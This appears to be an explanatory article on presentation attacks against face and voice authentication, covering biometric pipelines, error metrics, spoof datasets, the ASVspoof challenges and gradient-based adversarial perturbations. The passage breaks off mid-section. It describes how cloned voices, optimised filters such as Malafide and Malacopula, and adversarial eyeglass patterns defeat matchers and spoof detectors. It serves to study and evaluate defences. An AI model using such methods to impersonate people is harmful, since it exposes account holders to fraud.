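# Presentation attacks on face and voice authentication

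## How face and voice checks decide, and what counts as a presentation attack

Face and voice authentication lets people prove who they are with a camera or microphone instead of a password. People use it to unlock phones and log in to bank accounts, and online services use it to check that a new applicant matches the photo on an identity document. In a presentation attack, someone tries to fool the system by showing something to the camera or playing something to the microphone, such as a printed photo, a mask, a recording, a cloned voice, or a pattern computed to mislead the recognition model. If the attack works, the model accepts the input and the wrong person gets in, even though the software ran as designed and nobody broke into a server, copied a database or broke any encryption.

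Many of these attacks often succeed in the laboratory. It is much less clear whether they would work as easily against a phone or bank in daily use, because an experiment may test only one of the several components in a real login, or may give the attacker information that an outsider would lack. Judging the evidence therefore requires some knowledge of how a system processes a face or voice sample.

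### One login, from sensor to decision

Suppose Anna logs in to her bank with her face. When she enrolled some weeks ago, the app photographed her and the system stored a reference for later comparison, called a template. The steps that follow are much the same in most products, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021), an international standard for measuring accuracy, lists them.

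The camera captures a picture, called the sample. Software finds the face in it, crops it and may sharpen it. If the picture is too poor, the system prompts for another. A spoof detector then uses cues such as texture, depth or movement to check whether the sample comes from a live person, and can stop the login there. If the sample passes, it goes to the matcher, a model that reduces the picture to a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores how similar that list is to Anna's enrolled template. If the score exceeds a preset threshold, the system counts a match. A decision policy then determines the outcome. It may allow three tries, for instance, or also require a second proof of identity. A voice login goes through the same stages with speech instead of a picture.

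The order of these stages varies between systems, and some systems lack a stage. ISO/IEC put the spoof check after feature extraction, and it can run on the customer's phone or on a central server. A missing spoof check matters a great deal because the matcher does not do the same job. Spoof detectors are usually separate models, as Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) point out in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, and many current matchers without one accept a face re-photographed from a computer screen. Their experiment relied on this weakness. They showed pictures of 50 people on a laptop, filmed the screen with a phone, and found that the matchers still recognised the faces with few errors.

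Those errors would not have meant that the matcher was faulty. Its designers aim for numbers that vary little between samples of one person and greatly between people, but neither property separates a live face from a good picture of it. In the vocabulary standard for biometrics, ISO/IEC (2022) add this note to the term for a claim that the comparison has confirmed: "Confirmation does not determine truth". Confirmation shows only that the score met a threshold.

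### The similarity score

Many matchers compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For embeddings a and b, each with n numbers, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means more alike. Other matchers use the Euclidean distance between the two points, where a lower value means more alike, but they decide in the same way.

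Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, Anna's template is (2, 1, 2), which has magnitude 3, and the bank's threshold is 0.80.

- Anna's new picture gives (4, 4, 7), of length 9. The score is (8 + 4 + 14) / (3 × 9) = 26/27, or about 0.96. The system accepts her.
- Ben, a stranger, shows his own face. It gives (2, 2, −1), of length 3. The score between the two people is (4 + 2 − 2) / (3 × 3) = 4/9, or about 0.44, and the system rejects him.
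- Ben then alters what the camera sees, and the matcher now produces (2, 2, 1), also of length 3. The score is (4 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. The system accepts him as Anna.

Ben cannot set the third number directly, so he has to find a change to his face or his picture that moves it from −1 to 1. Anna's template, the threshold and the formula stay the same. A person looking at the altered picture might still see Ben, because a matcher may weigh facial features differently than people do.

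### Errors without an attacker

A matcher can make two kinds of mistake. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between a person and their own template that it wrongly rejects. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other.

In a hypothetical test, ten comparisons of people with their own templates score 0.96, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.79, 0.77, 0.72 and 0.58. Ten comparisons of people with someone else's template score 0.74, 0.66, 0.61, 0.52, 0.44, 0.38, 0.31, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08.

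| Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 70% |

The two rates are equal at 0.70, and researchers often quote the error rate at that point, called the equal error rate, as a single measure of a matcher. Login operators usually choose a stricter setting to keep the FMR low, because a genuine customer whom the system rejects can try again or use another method, according to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). The guidelines, which are the US standards institute's rules for federal online services, call for an FMR of one in 10,000 or better.

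Ben's altered picture scores 0.89, so it passes at the first three thresholds in the table. The fourth would stop it but would also reject seven of ten genuine attempts. Testing only with strangers' scores doesn't reveal this problem, because the measured FMR is zero at a threshold of 0.80, which Ben's picture still passes.

A false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000 covers only zero-effort attempts, in which people present their own face or voice and happen to resemble someone else. ISO/IEC exclude people who deliberately try to subvert the system from their accuracy tests. They also caution that comparisons between different people, which testers used to call "impostor trials", do not accurately model real impostors. NIST give this as one reason for allowing biometrics only a limited role. A very low FMR is good evidence that a stolen phone will not open for a random thief's own face, but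 it is almost no evidence that the phone will reject a picture of the owner.

The false accept rate and the false reject rate measure errors across a whole login, which may contain several comparisons. With an FMR of one in 10,000 and three permitted tries, a stranger's chance of getting in would be about three in 10,000 if the tries were independent. They are not quite independent, because the same stranger makes all three.

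### Errors under attack

Spoof detectors need different measures. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that a spoof detector passes as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine samples that it rejects as attacks. In the talk *Presentation Attack Detection*, Busch (2024), convenor of the ISO/IEC working group in the field, explains that the detector also has a threshold, so testers fix one rate and report the other. For example, "BPCER20" is the BPCER at the setting where APCER is 5%. He advises against using the equal error rate for spoof detectors.

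A fake that passes the spoof detector must still match the enrolled person, so neither figure measures how often an attacker would get in. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) measures this for the full system, as the share of impostor presentation attacks that both the spoof detector and the matcher accept. Suppose a tester holds 100 printed photos of enrolled people up to a camera. The spoof detector passes 20 of them, and the matcher accepts 15 of those 20. APCER is 20% and IAPAR is 15%. If the tester had bypassed the spoof detector and sent all 100 photos to the matcher, it might have accepted 80. A paper could truthfully report 80%, 20% or 15% for the same photos and product, depending on whether the researchers tested the matcher, the spoof detector or both together.

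A system can also reach an IAPAR of zero by rejecting everyone. To make this visible, the current standard includes a relative version that adds the false reject rate to IAPAR at the same threshold.

Even a correctly measured attack rate generalizes poorly beyond the test that produced it. Ordinary match rates measured on a large, representative group of volunteers should hold for another such group. But nobody can assemble a representative group of fakes, as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) explains, because the possible materials and methods have no obvious limit and attackers keep inventing more. The result also depends on the testers' skill, and a slight change in hardware or software can alter it. Testers therefore calculate APCER separately for each "species" of fake, meaning a class of fakes made by a common method.

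An example in the standard shows what an average would hide. Two systems are tested against ten species of fake. The first detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second detects 85% of attacks from each species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species can defeat it every time. If something prevents attackers from using that species, the first system is better. ISO/IEC conclude that an APCER above zero proves only that the fake can succeed, and that a different tester might get a higher or lower figure.

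### Logins, searches and selfie checks

Anna's login uses verification. She claims to be a particular customer, and the system compares her sample one-to-one with that customer's template. Identification is a one-to-many search, in which the system compares a sample with a whole database to find out who the person is. With an FMR of one in 10,000 and 10,000 enrolled people, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%, if the comparisons are independent. Large searches therefore need much stricter thresholds. Where a door uses identification and requires no name or card, an impostor may be able to open it by looking like anybody in the database.

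Verification happens at login and when someone opens an account remotely. At login, the service or the customer's phone already holds a template that the customer supplied, and an attacker who beats the check takes over an existing account. For a new account, no template exists yet, so the service asks for a selfie and compares it with the portrait on an identity document. An attacker who beats this check gets an account in another person's name.

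Attackers also face different obstacles in the two settings, so a success rate from one is weak evidence about the other. NIST's rules allow biometric login only together with a physical authenticator ("something you have"), so a convincing mask is useless without the owner's device. The rules favour comparison on that device over comparison at a central server, where an attack could reach many accounts, and they bar voice comparison outright. A remote applicant typically uses a phone or browser that is new to the service. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), the certification criteria of an industry group for login standards, has separate IAPAR criteria for biometric components and for face-based identity verification, and applies its section on injection attacks only to identity verification.

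### Where an attack enters

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) defines a presentation attack as anything that a person presents to the capture equipment "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". The definition depends on the person's intent, which no detector can observe. A customer who holds the phone at a strange angle may look much like an attacker to the software.

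The object does not have to be artificial either. Altered fingertips count, and so does make-up that a living person wears to resemble someone else. The person in the make-up is alive, so the standards use the term "presentation attack detection" and treat liveness detection as only one part of it.

The definition covers only attacks at the capture device, on a sensor that is working properly. The standard includes a diagram of the points where someone might attack a biometric system, and only the first, at the sensor, is a presentation attack. The second is between the sensor and feature extraction, where an attacker can replace the sample from the camera or microphone with another one. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (European Committee for Standardization, 2024) defines this replacement as an injection attack. Other points include the template store, the matcher, the decision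 and the links between them.

| Attack | Where it enters | Is the server untouched? |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | In front of the camera or microphone | Yes |
| Injection attack | Between the sensor and the extraction of features | Usually, if the attacker does it on their own phone or computer |
| Template theft | The store of templates | No, unless the templates are on a phone or card |
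| Server intrusion | The matcher, the threshold or the decision | No |

*Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2023) groups all attacks beyond the sensor as "indirect" attacks, which it says require access to the inner parts of the system and can be addressed by conventional computer security. That description fits template theft and server intrusion better than it fits injection. In a remote selfie check, the camera and app run on the applicant's own equipment, so an attacker can insert video after the camera without breaking into anything that belongs to the service. The server receives the injected video through the same channel as a real one.

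The distinction affects what a test result means. A spoof detector that looks for the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen may find neither in an injected file, because no paper or screen was in front of the camera. Defenders must also check whether the data came from a real sensor, and NIST recommends that services check the integrity of the sensor and the device around it. Regulators have begun to separate the two threats. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that European providers of services such as electronic signatures must have their biometric checks tested by the end of 2026, under rules that cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and matcher performance. ISO/IEC do not plan to publish the international standard for injection attacks until 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection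 Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

Morphing, a related technique, also falls outside the definition. A morph blends two people's portraits into one picture that matches both. The attacker submits it at enrolment, so the template is wrong from the start. ISO/IEC (2025) cover morphing in a separate standard.

### Impersonation and concealment

An impostor attacks a biometric system to be recognised as somebody else, while a concealer attacks it to avoid being recognised, for example by a camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist. The impostor has to raise the similarity with one particular template above the threshold, while the concealer only has to lower the similarity with their own template below it, in any direction. Concealment is generally easier, and a high success rate for it is no evidence that impersonation would succeed.

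Fitzsimmons and Czajka used a radio signal to disturb the camera of an unmodified phone. The signal drew faint coloured lines across the pictures, and the false non-match rate rose to as much as 100%. The attack is serious for anyone who relies on the camera to spot a known face, but it locks people out rather than letting an attacker in as someone else. It is also not a presentation attack in the ISO/IEC sense, because it interferes with the sensor itself. The subject here is impersonation, which is the danger for a login.

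### Spoofs and adversarial examples

A spoof is an ordinary fake, such as a photo, a mask, a recording or a cloned voice, that the attacker has not optimised against a particular model. It works by resembling the victim, so one good spoof may work against many products, and the attacker needs to know little about any of them. The raw material is often public. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues sort face spoofs into photos, videos and masks, and regard photos as the most critical threat because anyone can take one from a social network and print it or show it on a screen. An attacker can play a deepfake, a video in which software has swapped one face for another, to a camera or inject it as a file, so the word describes the content of an attack but not its route.

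An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered by optimisation so that a model gives the answer the attacker wants. Ben's second picture was an adversarial example if he found it by searching for changes that raised the score. The search exploits how a particular matcher turns pictures or sounds into numbers, so the result may look or sound nothing like Anna. If Ben prints the altered pattern on a pair of glasses and wears them in front of the camera, he is making a presentation attack. If he feeds the altered picture into the app as a file, he is making an injection attack, and he avoids the blur, glare and changes of angle that might spoil the pattern. Many experiments also bypass the camera or microphone, so their success rates apply to injection attacks.

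The difficulty of the search depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see inside the model and calculate how each small change to the input would change the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, which may be scores or just "accepted" or "rejected". Fitzsimmons and Czajka observe that existing research typically assumes white-box access or partial knowledge of the model. An outsider attacking a bank's login rarely has either, and can make only a limited number of attempts. Under NIST's rules, a system with a spoof detector may allow at most ten failed attempts in a row before it imposes a delay of at least 30 seconds on each further try, and at most 100 before it disables the biometric login. An attacker whose black-box search needs thousands of outputs would have to get them elsewhere, for instance from a copy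 of the same product or from a similar model on the attacker's own computer.

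## Benchmark experiments with photos, masks, recordings and cloned voices

A matcher does not distinguish a live face from a good picture of it, so it should accept a printed photo that shows an enrolled user's eyes, nose and jaw. Making the matcher more accurate does not help and may hurt, because a matcher that tolerates more variation in genuine pictures can also accept more fakes. The spoof detector is therefore the main obstacle to a spoof of decent quality.

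*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a voice matcher with no spoof detector resisted fake voices. The equal error rate was 5.22% when impostors were strangers using their own voices, and 32.11% when impostors used computer-generated or altered voices. The second figure understates the risk for a matcher already in service, because it is measured at a stricter threshold, where the matcher also rejects 32% of genuine speakers. At the threshold that suits strangers, the matcher would have accepted an even larger share of the fakes.

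Some fake voices fail even without a detector. In a smaller development set, three of the eight speech generators produced errors of 1.47% to 2.13%, close to the 1.88% produced by strangers, presumably because the generated voices did not resemble their targets closely enough.

### Kinds of spoof

The simplest face spoof is a printed photo. It is flat and still, although an attacker can cut out the eyes, hold the paper to his face and blink through it. A screen replay shows a photo or video on a phone or tablet, and a video adds natural movement. Masks are three-dimensional and may be rigid and 3D-printed or made of soft silicone. *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM* (Shadman, Murshed and Hussain, 2025) also lists accessories, false or natural facial hair, and make-up. Make-up doesn't change the attacker's bone structure, so the matcher has a better chance of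 rejecting him.

Replay is the oldest attack on voice systems. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers found in the 1990s that a recording of the victim could get past early systems. A recording contains only what the victim said, so it is of limited use against a login that asks for a new sentence each time. Speech synthesis removes that limit by turning typed text into speech in the victim's voice. Voice conversion makes the attacker's own speech sound like the victim while keeping the words.

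Older synthesisers use unit selection, which cuts recordings of the victim into short pieces and joins them in a new order. Many newer ones are "zero-shot", meaning they can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech without being retrained for each victim. The older method can still fool a matcher better than newer ones. Of the 16 attacks in the main ASVspoof 5 test, a unit-selection system called MaryTTS fooled the matcher best, giving it an equal error rate of 49.80%, which is close to chance. A listener can hear the joins, but every piece between them is the victim's real voice.

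### What spoof detectors look for

Early detectors of face spoofing used texture, frequency patterns and motion, cues that researchers picked by hand. *DINOFAS* (2026) traces the move from these detectors to neural networks that learn cues from labelled examples. A print has the grain of paper and ink. A screen has a grid of pixels, and when it overlaps with the camera sensor's grid, the picture shows moiré, the wavy bands seen in photographs of televisions.

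Researchers often steer the network towards a physical cue by giving it a second task during training. For depth, it must map how far each part of the face is from the camera, and the correct map for a print or screen is flat. *From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) mentions reflection maps as a similar aid, since glossy paper and glass reflect light differently from skin. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) lists the pulse as another, which a camera can detect because the blood under the skin changes the face's colour very slightly with each heartbeat. None of these cues detects every spoof, since a silicone mask has depth and a good video of a living person may preserve some of the pulse.

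A detector may also rely on features that its designers never intended it to use. Shadman and colleagues trained a detector on about 131,000 pictures, half of them spoofs, and drew heat maps of the areas that most influenced its decisions. For one live picture, two of the three most important areas were not on the face. For a spoof that the detector wrongly accepted, one of the most important areas was the side of the person's body. These are single examples, and different ways of drawing the maps sometimes gave different results for the same picture, but the examples are consistent with a common suspicion that detectors learn the setting of a photograph along with the face.

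Voice detectors look for errors in the spectrum, the mix of frequencies at each moment. Most synthesisers end with a vocoder, which turns a predicted spectrum into a waveform and leaves faint regularities that human speech lacks. Replays carry traces of the extra microphone and loudspeaker the sound has passed through, and often of a second room.

A detector can also identify fake speech from incidental features such as silence and loudness. In the raw material for ASVspoof 5, one synthesiser left shorter pauses than human readers did. A detector that measured only the length of the opening silence could have reached an equal error rate of 23.56% on that synthesiser, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other generators scaled every recording to the same peak loudness, which identified them almost without error. An attacker could remove either clue by adding a pause or turning down the volume,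 and a detector that relied on it would fail.

Wang and colleagues therefore trimmed the silences at random, evened out the peaks and cut the recordings to random lengths. Afterwards, most of these clues worked little better than guessing. The closing silence remained somewhat useful because its error was 59.38%, and reversing a rule that does worse than guessing makes it do better. The team changed only the development and test recordings, so a careless designer can still build a detector that depends on the clues in the training recordings.

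### Face datasets, and what happens between them

A benchmark for face-spoofing detectors is a collection of genuine and spoofed pictures or videos, with one part for training and another for testing. These collections have grown from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds of thousands of faces.

| Dataset | Size | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA-FASD (2012) | 600 videos of 50 people | Bent photos, photos with cut-out eyes, screen replays |
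| Idiap Replay-Attack (2012) | 1,300 videos of 50 people | Prints, photos and videos on screens |
| MSU-MFSD (2015) | 280 videos of 35 people | Prints, screen replays |
| OULU-NPU (2017) | 4,950 videos of 55 people | Prints from two printers, replays on two displays |
| SiW (2018) | 4,478 videos of 165 people | Prints, screen replays |
| CelebA-Spoof (2020) | 625,537 pictures of 10,177 people | Prints, paper cut-outs, screens, masks |
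| WFAS (2023) | 529,571 live and 853,729 spoofed pictures | 17 kinds, flat and three-dimensional |

When training and test pictures come from the same dataset, they usually share cameras, rooms, printers and screens, and detectors do well. But a detector with high overall accuracy can still miss many spoofs. Shadman and colleagues' detector classified 93.33% of its test pictures from CelebA-Spoof correctly and rejected only 0.95% of the genuine ones (BPCER), but it passed 12.4% of the spoofs (APCER).

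To test whether a detector generalizes, researchers train it on some datasets and test it on another. They usually use four datasets (MSU-MFSD, OULU-NPU and the two from 2012), training on three and testing on the fourth, and repeat this until each has been the test set. *DIME* (2026) reports results as the half total error rate, the average of the share of spoofs accepted and the share of genuine faces rejected. A detector first trained to fill in hidden parts of single face pictures had an error of 11.32%. A different form of this initial training, on the same pictures, reduced the error to 8.11%.

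So how a designer prepares a network can change its error by more than a quarter, even against the same attacks. The size of the cross-dataset gap is harder to state. Averaging the two rates of Shadman and colleagues in the same way gives 6.7%, not far below 8.11%, but the networks and datasets differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse one detector does on a new dataset. Reviews of the field are clearer that detectors do worse on unfamiliar data. *DINOFAS* describes a considerable drop in performance under new cameras, lighting, picture quality and spoofing materials. It attributes the drop to the common practice of training a detector only to sort pictures into "live" and "spoof", which makes it rely on the artefacts of the attacks it has seen.

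The popular four-dataset test is also easier than it sounds, because the attacks in all four datasets are prints and screen replays. Moving a detector from one dataset to another tests it on new people, cameras and printers, but not on new types of attack such as silicone masks.

### The ASVspoof series

Voice research has a more orderly record because most of it has been done through one series of public challenges, ASVspoof, which grew out of a conference session in 2013. In each edition, the organisers publish recordings for training, then release unlabelled ones for teams to score.

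The first ASVspoof challenge, in 2015, tested the detection of synthetic and converted speech. The 2017 edition tested the detection of replayed recordings. In 2019 the organisers included replayed speech and added speech generated by neural networks such as WaveNet and Tacotron. For 2021 they passed recordings through phone lines and compression, and gave the teams no training material that matched the test.

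*ASVspoof 2021* (2021) called the results "extremely encouraging" because those for phone speech and compressed deepfakes were close to those of earlier editions, but replayed speech was difficult to detect in real rooms. A longer, more cautious analysis, *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), found that the detectors were robust to transmission and, to some extent, to compression, but that their deepfake detection did not generalize from one source of recordings to another.

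The good results were open to doubt because most of the editions used the same university recordings of about 100 speakers, made in a nearly echo-free chamber. Real callers do not sound like that, and an attacker would seldom have such clean recordings of a victim to copy.

### ASVspoof 5

For the fifth edition, in 2024, the organisers switched to LibriVox, a library of audiobooks that volunteers read at home with their own equipment. This gave them nearly 2,000 speakers. The training set has 18,797 genuine and 163,560 fake recordings, and the test set for spoof detection has 138,688 genuine and 542,086 fake ones. The speakers and the algorithms that produced the fakes differ between sets, with eight algorithms for training, eight for development and 16 for the test.

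The organisers also let the contributors who built the fakes adjust their systems over several rounds by testing them on stand-in matchers and spoof detectors. Few took up the offer, but those who did raised the stand-ins' error rates. Finally, the organisers compressed most of the test recordings, for example with MP3, a neural-network codec or a simulated phone call.

The test includes no replay through the air. For the login task, the organisers assumed that the attacker feeds the fake directly into the phone line, which is called an injection attack. The results therefore do not show how well the same fakes would work if played from a loudspeaker to Anna's phone.

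Teams could enter a spoof detector alone or a complete system with a matcher. They could also choose between a "closed" condition, with only the official training data, and an "open" one, which allowed large models that had already learned from huge amounts of other speech. The complete systems needed a score that covers all three ways to fail. The organisers used the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF):

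a-DCF = 1.58 × (genuine speakers rejected) + 0.16 × (strangers accepted) + 0.84 × (spoofs accepted)

Each bracket is a share between 0 and 1. The weights are based on an assumed phone service where about 5% of calls are spoofs, about 1% come from strangers, and a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection. A system that rejects 5% of genuine speakers and accepts 1% of strangers and 4% of spoofs scores 0.079 + 0.0016 + 0.0336, or about 0.11, while a system that accepts everybody scores 1.

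Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, published the results. The best and baseline scores were as follows.

| System | Spoof detector alone, equal error rate | Complete system, lowest a-DCF |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry, open condition | 2.59% | 0.0756 |
| Best entry, closed condition | 8.61% | 0.2814 |
| Better baseline | 29.12% | 0.5741 |
| Weaker baseline | 36.04% | 0.6806 |
| Matcher with no spoof detector | – | 0.6869 |

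At the threshold that gave the best score, 0.0756, the system accepted at most 9% of spoofs and rejected at most 4.8% of genuine speakers. Each limit is the rate the formula would give if that type of error accounted for the whole score.

The baselines matter because they were respected detectors. In *Malafide*, Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) tested one of them, AASIST, on data from the 2019 challenge and found an equal error rate of only 0.71%. On ASVspoof 5, its error rate was 29.12%, even after training on the new material. Combining it with the matcher produced the 0.6806 in the table, almost the same as using no spoof detector. Compression explains part of the increase in errors, but AASIST still had an error rate of 25.28% on the recordings that the organisers left uncompressed. The 2019 figure would therefore have greatly understated the risk to a voice login.

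Systems recovered much of the lost performance in the open condition. Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues (2024) entered both conditions. They report in *ASASVIcomtech* that the network they trained for the closed condition achieved no noteworthy results, but that a combination of systems using pre-trained models was very competitive in the open one.

### Malafide and Malacopula

Seven of the 16 attacks in the test were adversarial examples built from ordinary fakes. The contributors passed a synthetic or converted voice through a filter that they had optimised against a model. They used two kinds of filter, Malafide against the spoof detector and Malacopula against the matcher.

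Malafide works somewhat like the equaliser on a stereo, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Panariello and colleagues look for the filter m that gives a set of fake recordings s₁, s₂, … the highest total score from the detector D:

maximise over m: D(s₁ ∗ m) + D(s₂ ∗ m) + …

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, in which each point of the new sound is a weighted sum of neighbouring points of the old one. The researchers keep the central weight at 1 so that most of the original sound survives and the matcher still matches it to the victim. They compute one filter for each speech generator, and it also works on recordings that weren't used to compute it. One of their filters suppressed a few narrow frequency bands, evidently the ones where the detector found traces of the generator.

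On the 2019 data, a filter optimised against AASIST raised its equal error rate from 0.71% to as much as 13.87%. Filters made for another detector, RawNet2, which represent an attacker without access to AASIST, raised AASIST's error to 2.35% at most. Filters made for AASIST had a larger effect on RawNet2, raising its error from 3.29% to as much as 23.93%. A third detector, built on a large pre-trained speech model, reached 12.30% when attacked directly, but the attack had little effect when this detector was combined with a matcher, apparently because the distortion needed to fool the detector damaged the voice so much that the matcher rejected it.

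In ASVspoof 5, the Malafide filter raised the error of the detector AASIST on one synthesiser's fakes from 16.44% to 50.02%. This is a white-box result, because the contributors had optimised the filter against AASIST. The matcher's error on the same fakes fell from 44.64% to 34.28%. The filter made the fakes harder to detect but also less like the victim's voice, and testing only the detector would have missed the second effect.

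Malacopula aims at the matcher and needs a separate filter for each victim. It adds together filtered copies of the sound and of its powers:

y = m₁ ∗ x + m₂ ∗ x² + m₃ ∗ x³ + …

The filters were adjusted until the embedding of y came as close as possible to that of a genuine recording of the victim. On three generators the matcher's error rose from 15.77% to 34.68%, from 27.52% to 37.14% and from 9.96% to 29.30%, with larger increases for the generators whose fakes had been less effective to begin with. The filters had been optimised on a different matcher from the one tested, so these gains did not depend on inside knowledge of the target.

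The filtered recordings sound poor. An automatic measure of speech quality, not designed to detect spoofing, distinguished the Malacopula fakes from genuine speech with error rates of about 1% to 5%. A service could easily add such a check, although an attacker who knew about it might optimise the filter to pass it too. *2D-Malafide* (2024) applied the same kind of filter to images and made detectors of deepfake faces considerably less effective, including some not used to compute the filter.

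### Other recordings and newer generators

In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) asked the five best teams in the open detection track to run their unchanged systems on other datasets, and four agreed. In-the-Wild, the last dataset in the table, contains real and fake speech of politicians and celebrities, collected from the internet.

| Test recordings | Equal error rates of the four detectors |
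|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.30% to 4.33% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.40% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.27% to 26.63% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone speech | 13.13% to 25.57% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.63% to 14.87% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.85% to 14.71% |

These results measure the cross-dataset gap more cleanly than the face results, because every test used the same four systems. Their errors at least tripled in most cases. The detectors had adapted to the speakers, recording conditions and generators of one collection. Progress in speech generation cannot explain the increase, because the fakes that caused it were older than the detectors, some by nearly a decade.

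Newer speech generators are not consistently harder to detect than older ones. Under the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect was the old MaryTTS, while XTTS, a recent zero-shot synthesiser that works in 16 languages, was among the easiest. When detectors used large pre-trained models, MaryTTS became one of the easiest and YourTTS, another zero-shot synthesiser, was the hardest. YourTTS was still the hardest in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), where a detector with an error of 3.60% over the whole test had 7.74% on YourTTS and 0.48% on XTTS. The same detector had an error of 0.03% on a different dataset, SpoofCeleb.

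Fakes made with neural codecs, which compress speech with a network and rebuild it, are harder to detect. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on seven different mixtures of ASVspoof data and tested it on Codecfake, a collection of such fakes. The error never fell below 21.68%. On DFADD, a collection from two other recent families of generators, the error ranged from 1.46% to 20.95% depending on the training mixture. The right training examples can evidently make a new kind of fake easy to detect, but a designer has to know which ones to use.

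Neural codecs and noise-removal software can leave the same traces in genuine speech that detectors find in synthetic voices. As phones and calling apps adopt these techniques, a detector that relies on such traces will begin to reject real customers.

### Thresholds and rankings

All the equal error rates above use a threshold that the organisers could find only afterwards, from the correct answers. They also scored each entry at a threshold fixed in advance from the assumed penalties for errors. The winner of the open detection track, with its equal error rate of 2.59%, passed every fake at this setting because its scores all lay between 0 and 1 and the fixed threshold was about −0.64. Two more of the top five failed in the same way. The third-placed team had calibrated its scores beforehand and did only slightly worse at the fixed threshold.

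Wang and colleagues mostly fixed this failure by converting the winner's scores to the expected scale with a one-line formula. A company would normally tune the threshold on its own recordings anyway. But it cannot tune for an attack it has no recordings of, and a threshold that works for old fakes may be wrong for new ones.

A benchmark's ranking of detectors is more reliable than its error rates, at least for the attacks it tests. In ASVspoof 5, the best entries beat the baselines by a wide margin, which is good evidence that pre-trained speech models help against the 16 attacks in that test. Small differences between detectors are weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues tried four detectors on other datasets, and the one with the highest error on ASVspoof 5 (4.33%) had the lowest on In-the-Wild (6.85%).

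An average is of little use when the attacker can choose the type of fake, as in the ISO/IEC example of the ten species, so the 7.74% for YourTTS is a better guide than the 3.60% for the whole test. The 7.74% applies only if the attacker uses a generator that was in the test, and the generators in ASVspoof 5 date from 2024 or earlier.

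## The theory of inputs optimised to be accepted

The Malafide and Malacopula filters start from a cloned voice and change it in whatever way most raises a model's score. The same kind of search can start from the attacker's own face or voice. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, state the general problem: find an input whose similarity to the enrolled person exceeds the threshold. For Ben, who wants to pass as Anna, it looks like this:

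maximise over δ: s(x + δ, Anna), within a limit on δ

Here x is Ben's picture as a list of pixel values, δ is the list of changes to them, and s is the similarity between the resulting embedding and Anna's template. Ben can stop once s passes the threshold.

δ may be limited in size or location. A size limit forbids changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε, so that a person sees no difference. A location limit allows large changes, but only within a chosen region. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) confined the changes to printed eyeglass frames.

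Many researchers define these attacks as invisible to humans. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes impersonation as adding a perturbation that the human eye cannot perceive. But Sharif and colleagues point out that nobody is watching when someone tries to unlock a stolen phone, unlike at an airport where staff watch the cameras. An experiment that tightly limits the size of the perturbation can therefore understate what an unobserved attacker could do.

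The attacker also has to decide how high to push the score. In some of the earliest work on adversarial examples, researchers looked for the smallest change that would alter a model's answer. A sample that barely passes on the computer may fail if the camera blurs it slightly, so an attacker who has to use a camera would rather raise the score as high as possible.

### Why tiny changes add up

In a white-box attack, Ben can calculate the gradient, a list that gives the effect on the score of a slight increase in each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very simple way to use it. Every input moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever helps. They used it to raise a classifier's error. Adapted to impersonation, the step is:

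δ = ε × sign(gradient of s)

The step is easiest to understand for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, the step changes the score by ε × m × n. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε.

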